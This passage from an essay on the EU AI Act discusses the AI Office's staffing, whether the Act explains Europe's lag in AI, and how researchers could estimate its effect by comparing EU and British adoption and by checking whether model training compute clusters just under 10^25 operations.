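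The AI Office may be too small for the work. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that 40 of the Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety before its powers took effect. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites the think tank Pour Demain, which recommends at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models. People who share Krier's concern for state capacity could support that recommendation whatever they think of the Act.

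### Innovation in Europe

Krier says in his essay that crude rules stifle innovation, but he doesn't blame the Act for Europe's record in AI. Other critics do. *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?*, a 2025 post on the economics blog Silicon Continent, describes an American entrepreneur who builds software that adapts lessons to each child. He told the blog that he wouldn't enter the European market because his product would soon be illegal there.

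That overstates the law. The Act bans software that infers pupils' emotions, but it allows adaptive teaching software that meets the high-risk requirements. The story is still evidence of a drawback, because a company is absent whether the law keeps it out or it stays away out of caution or confusion.

The blog also reports that American companies produced 40 large foundation models in 2024, Chinese companies 15 and European companies three. The Act can't explain much of that gap, because none of its duties applied before 2025. Companies may have changed their plans in anticipation, but American companies were already ahead before the Act existed.

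Europe had fallen behind well before AI. Meyers points out that in the 1990s, computers and the internet brought American services a productivity boom that Europe missed. Citing the legal scholar Anu Bradford, he says other factors seem to hold back European growth much more than regulation does.

Capital, energy and market fragmentation are the obvious candidates, and each should affect different companies. Expensive electricity mainly hurts companies that train or run large models. A shortage of venture capital hurts start-ups whatever they build. Fragmentation hurts firms that try to expand across borders, and the Act could reduce it or make it worse. One law can replace 27 national ones, but Meyers fears that national authorities will interpret it differently, as they did with the EU's data protection law. A data protection office and a product safety office may disagree on what counts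 as an acceptable risk.

Evidence about customers is mixed so far. Companies in the Bertelsmann study said that buyers hesitated for fear of breaking the law, but Empion added that it wasn't losing deals over this. Meyers says technology firms appear to have delayed some features in Europe at least partly because of the Act. Data protection law can also delay the same features.

With better data, researchers could separate these causes by comparing AI adoption in the EU and Britain, which has similar data protection law but not the Act. They could look at a high-risk use, such as recruitment, and a lightly regulated one, such as marketing. Suppose that in the two years after the high-risk rules start in December 2027, the share of British firms using AI rises by 10 percentage points for each use, while the EU share rises by 7 points for marketing and 4 for recruitment. The 3-point gap in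 marketing would reflect capital, energy and everything else that holds back European firms generally. The gap in recruitment would be 6 points, and the extra 3 would be a rough estimate of the Act's effect.

The estimate would be too low if firms had already given up on recruitment tools before the rules began, and too high if other employment laws had tightened at the same time. Researchers can check for the first problem using the 2026 decision to postpone the high-risk rules. If fear of the rules was holding companies back, investment in recruitment tools should have risen after the postponement while investment in marketing tools continued on its earlier trend.

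The rules for general-purpose models need a different test. If developers are shrinking their models to avoid the upper tier, an unusual number of new models should have training compute just under 10^25 operations.
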